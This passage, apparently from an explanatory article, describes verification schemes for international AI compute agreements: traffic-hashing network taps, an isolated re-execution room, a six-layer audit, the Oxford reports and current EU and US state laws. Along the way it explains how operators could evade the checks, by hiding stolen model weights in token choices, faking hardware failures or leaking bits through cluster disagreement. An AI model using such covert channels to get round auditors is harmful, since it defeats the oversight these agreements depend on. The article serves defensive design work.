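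Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of the light signal that carries the hashes, so the operator can check that the auditor's device sends nothing else. The tap also overwrites the parts of network messages where a cheat could hide data, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't encode information. Some of the overwritten parts need random values, which the tap produces by combining a number from each side. Each side commits to its number before seeing the other's.

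Both sides must still make sure that information can't bypass the tap, for example through a hidden cable, a radio signal or a pattern in the building's power use. The tap also only limits how much of a secret computation's result can get out, and doesn't stop the computation from running. A limit low enough to prevent the theft of a large model could still let out the result of a secret job, which might be a useful answer of a few hundred bytes.

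The largest remaining gap is that weight thieves could hide data in the choice between similar tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if auditors tolerate rounding differences, 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could send out 40 megabits per second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would remove most of this bandwidth. An operator could also send data by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, but only at about a thousand bits a day.

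Cankaya and colleagues haven't built a demonstration device, but they expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build one and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while one typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, but these are designed for settings where everyone trusts whoever runs them.

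### A room that neither side controls

The institute's design combines taps like these with sampled re-execution. It is meant for an agreement between rival governments and would work with existing AI chips:

1. Taps hash the traffic of a group of AI servers. The operator stores the original data and a list of the jobs that produced it.
2. The auditor later chooses hashes at random and sends the choices over a one-way link into an isolated room inside the data center.
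3. The operator supplies the original data. Three small clusters in the room check it against the hashes. The operator trusts one cluster, the auditor trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. Each cluster repeats the sampled jobs and screens them for violations of the agreed rules.
5. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If nothing is wrong, it might consist only of the hashes that the auditor asked about.

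The room needs fast AI chips to repeat the work, and those chips may themselves be untrustworthy. Cankaya therefore uses a small, simple computer to control them. This computer gives the chips the inputs but not the operator's claimed output, then checks whether their result matches it. A sabotaged chip can't copy an output it hasn't received, so it has to do the computation to produce a match.

Cankaya thinks the equipment should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These are targets, and nobody has measured the cost of a working system. For a $35.8 billion site like Colossus 2, the targets would be about $3.6 billion and $358 million.

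The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, and mostly text crosses the boundary around them. A large training run needs a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links inside it. If tapping those links is too expensive, auditors would have to guard the whole training site as a single unit.

### False alarms, secrets and missing parts

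A mismatch in the isolated room could come from a cheat, a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it screened two million, and one honest job in a million failed for technical reasons, it would raise two false alarms a day. Governments would soon abandon the agreement if they treated each one as a violation, but getting used to ignoring them would let cheats pass off real violations as technical faults. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, but the draft leaves that procedure open.

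The room is also a new place from which secrets could leak. The auditor's cluster handles the operator's weights and customer data, so Cankaya considers even a leak of a few bits serious. The cluster could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, which would block the result, so the two sides would have to limit how many faults they accept before they investigate. Putting a room in every data center means more places to guard, but sharing one room among several sites requires encrypted secrets to leave their buildings.

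The system is still a research plan, and several things it needs don't exist yet. No one has built the traffic-cleaning device in fixed hardware, which would be harder to tamper with than reprogrammable equipment. The system also needs shielding and power filters that can be mass-produced, and public figures on what kinds of traffic AI data centers exchange with the outside. Cankaya published the design as a draft so that specialists could find its mistakes.

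### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose using several kinds of evidence, so that a flaw in one doesn't defeat the whole audit. In principle, each of their six layers could test all four claims about an operator's work:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the chips' work | Auditors must trust the suppliers, and some flaws are permanent |
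| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, with sampled re-execution | Total activity, compared with declared jobs | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | A few loyal accomplices may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Information gathered without the operator's help | Other countries can't easily check it |

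The last three rely on people and could start soonest. Developing a leading model has involved many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. An operator would also need accomplices to tamper with chips or sensors, so staff could expose an attack on the technical checks as well as a secret run. But a secret project may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

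If the six layers were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 98 percent of the time. In practice, a government that controls both the building and the staff might defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues think operators could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They give no total cost for the system.

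### The Oxford reports

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which kinds of agreement governments could check. They concluded that rules on data center computations can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even then.

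One proposed route uses the trusted execution environments in existing chips to commit to the code and data in each job. A second uses network devices and sealed enclosures to commit to all the traffic. In both, the operator later sends encrypted data to a neutral data center that governments have built and guard together. The center checks the data against the commitments and the rules without revealing the data to either side. Using both routes would give auditors a second source of evidence if one failed.

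The neutral center is easier to guard than a separate room at every site, but confidential data has to be sent there. The institute's design avoids this by keeping the data in the operator's building. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install the network devices within months, but say the difficulty and cost of doing so at scale are uncertain. The neutral center also needs more design work before anyone could trust it with state secrets.

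The Oxford group also assumes that developers will learn to train large models efficiently across many scattered sites, so auditors would have to monitor small data centers as well as large ones. Covering small sites makes the proposal harder to evade than one limited to the largest clusters, but it would require more devices and inspections, and auditors would have more secrets to protect.

### What current laws require

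Existing laws place much lighter duties on developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The developer must also document the computation and data used in training. The Commission can request these documents and evaluate the model, but the Act doesn't require anyone to repeat the training.

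California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish similar frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

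In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor can examine a company's safety practices through documents, interviews and tests of its models, without re-running any training.

None of these duties, in the EU or the three states, requires recomputation. They also give regulators no general power to monitor data center traffic or account for every chip, so regulators would depend heavily on the developer's own figures. If a company left a run out of those figures, regulators might first learn of it from an employee.
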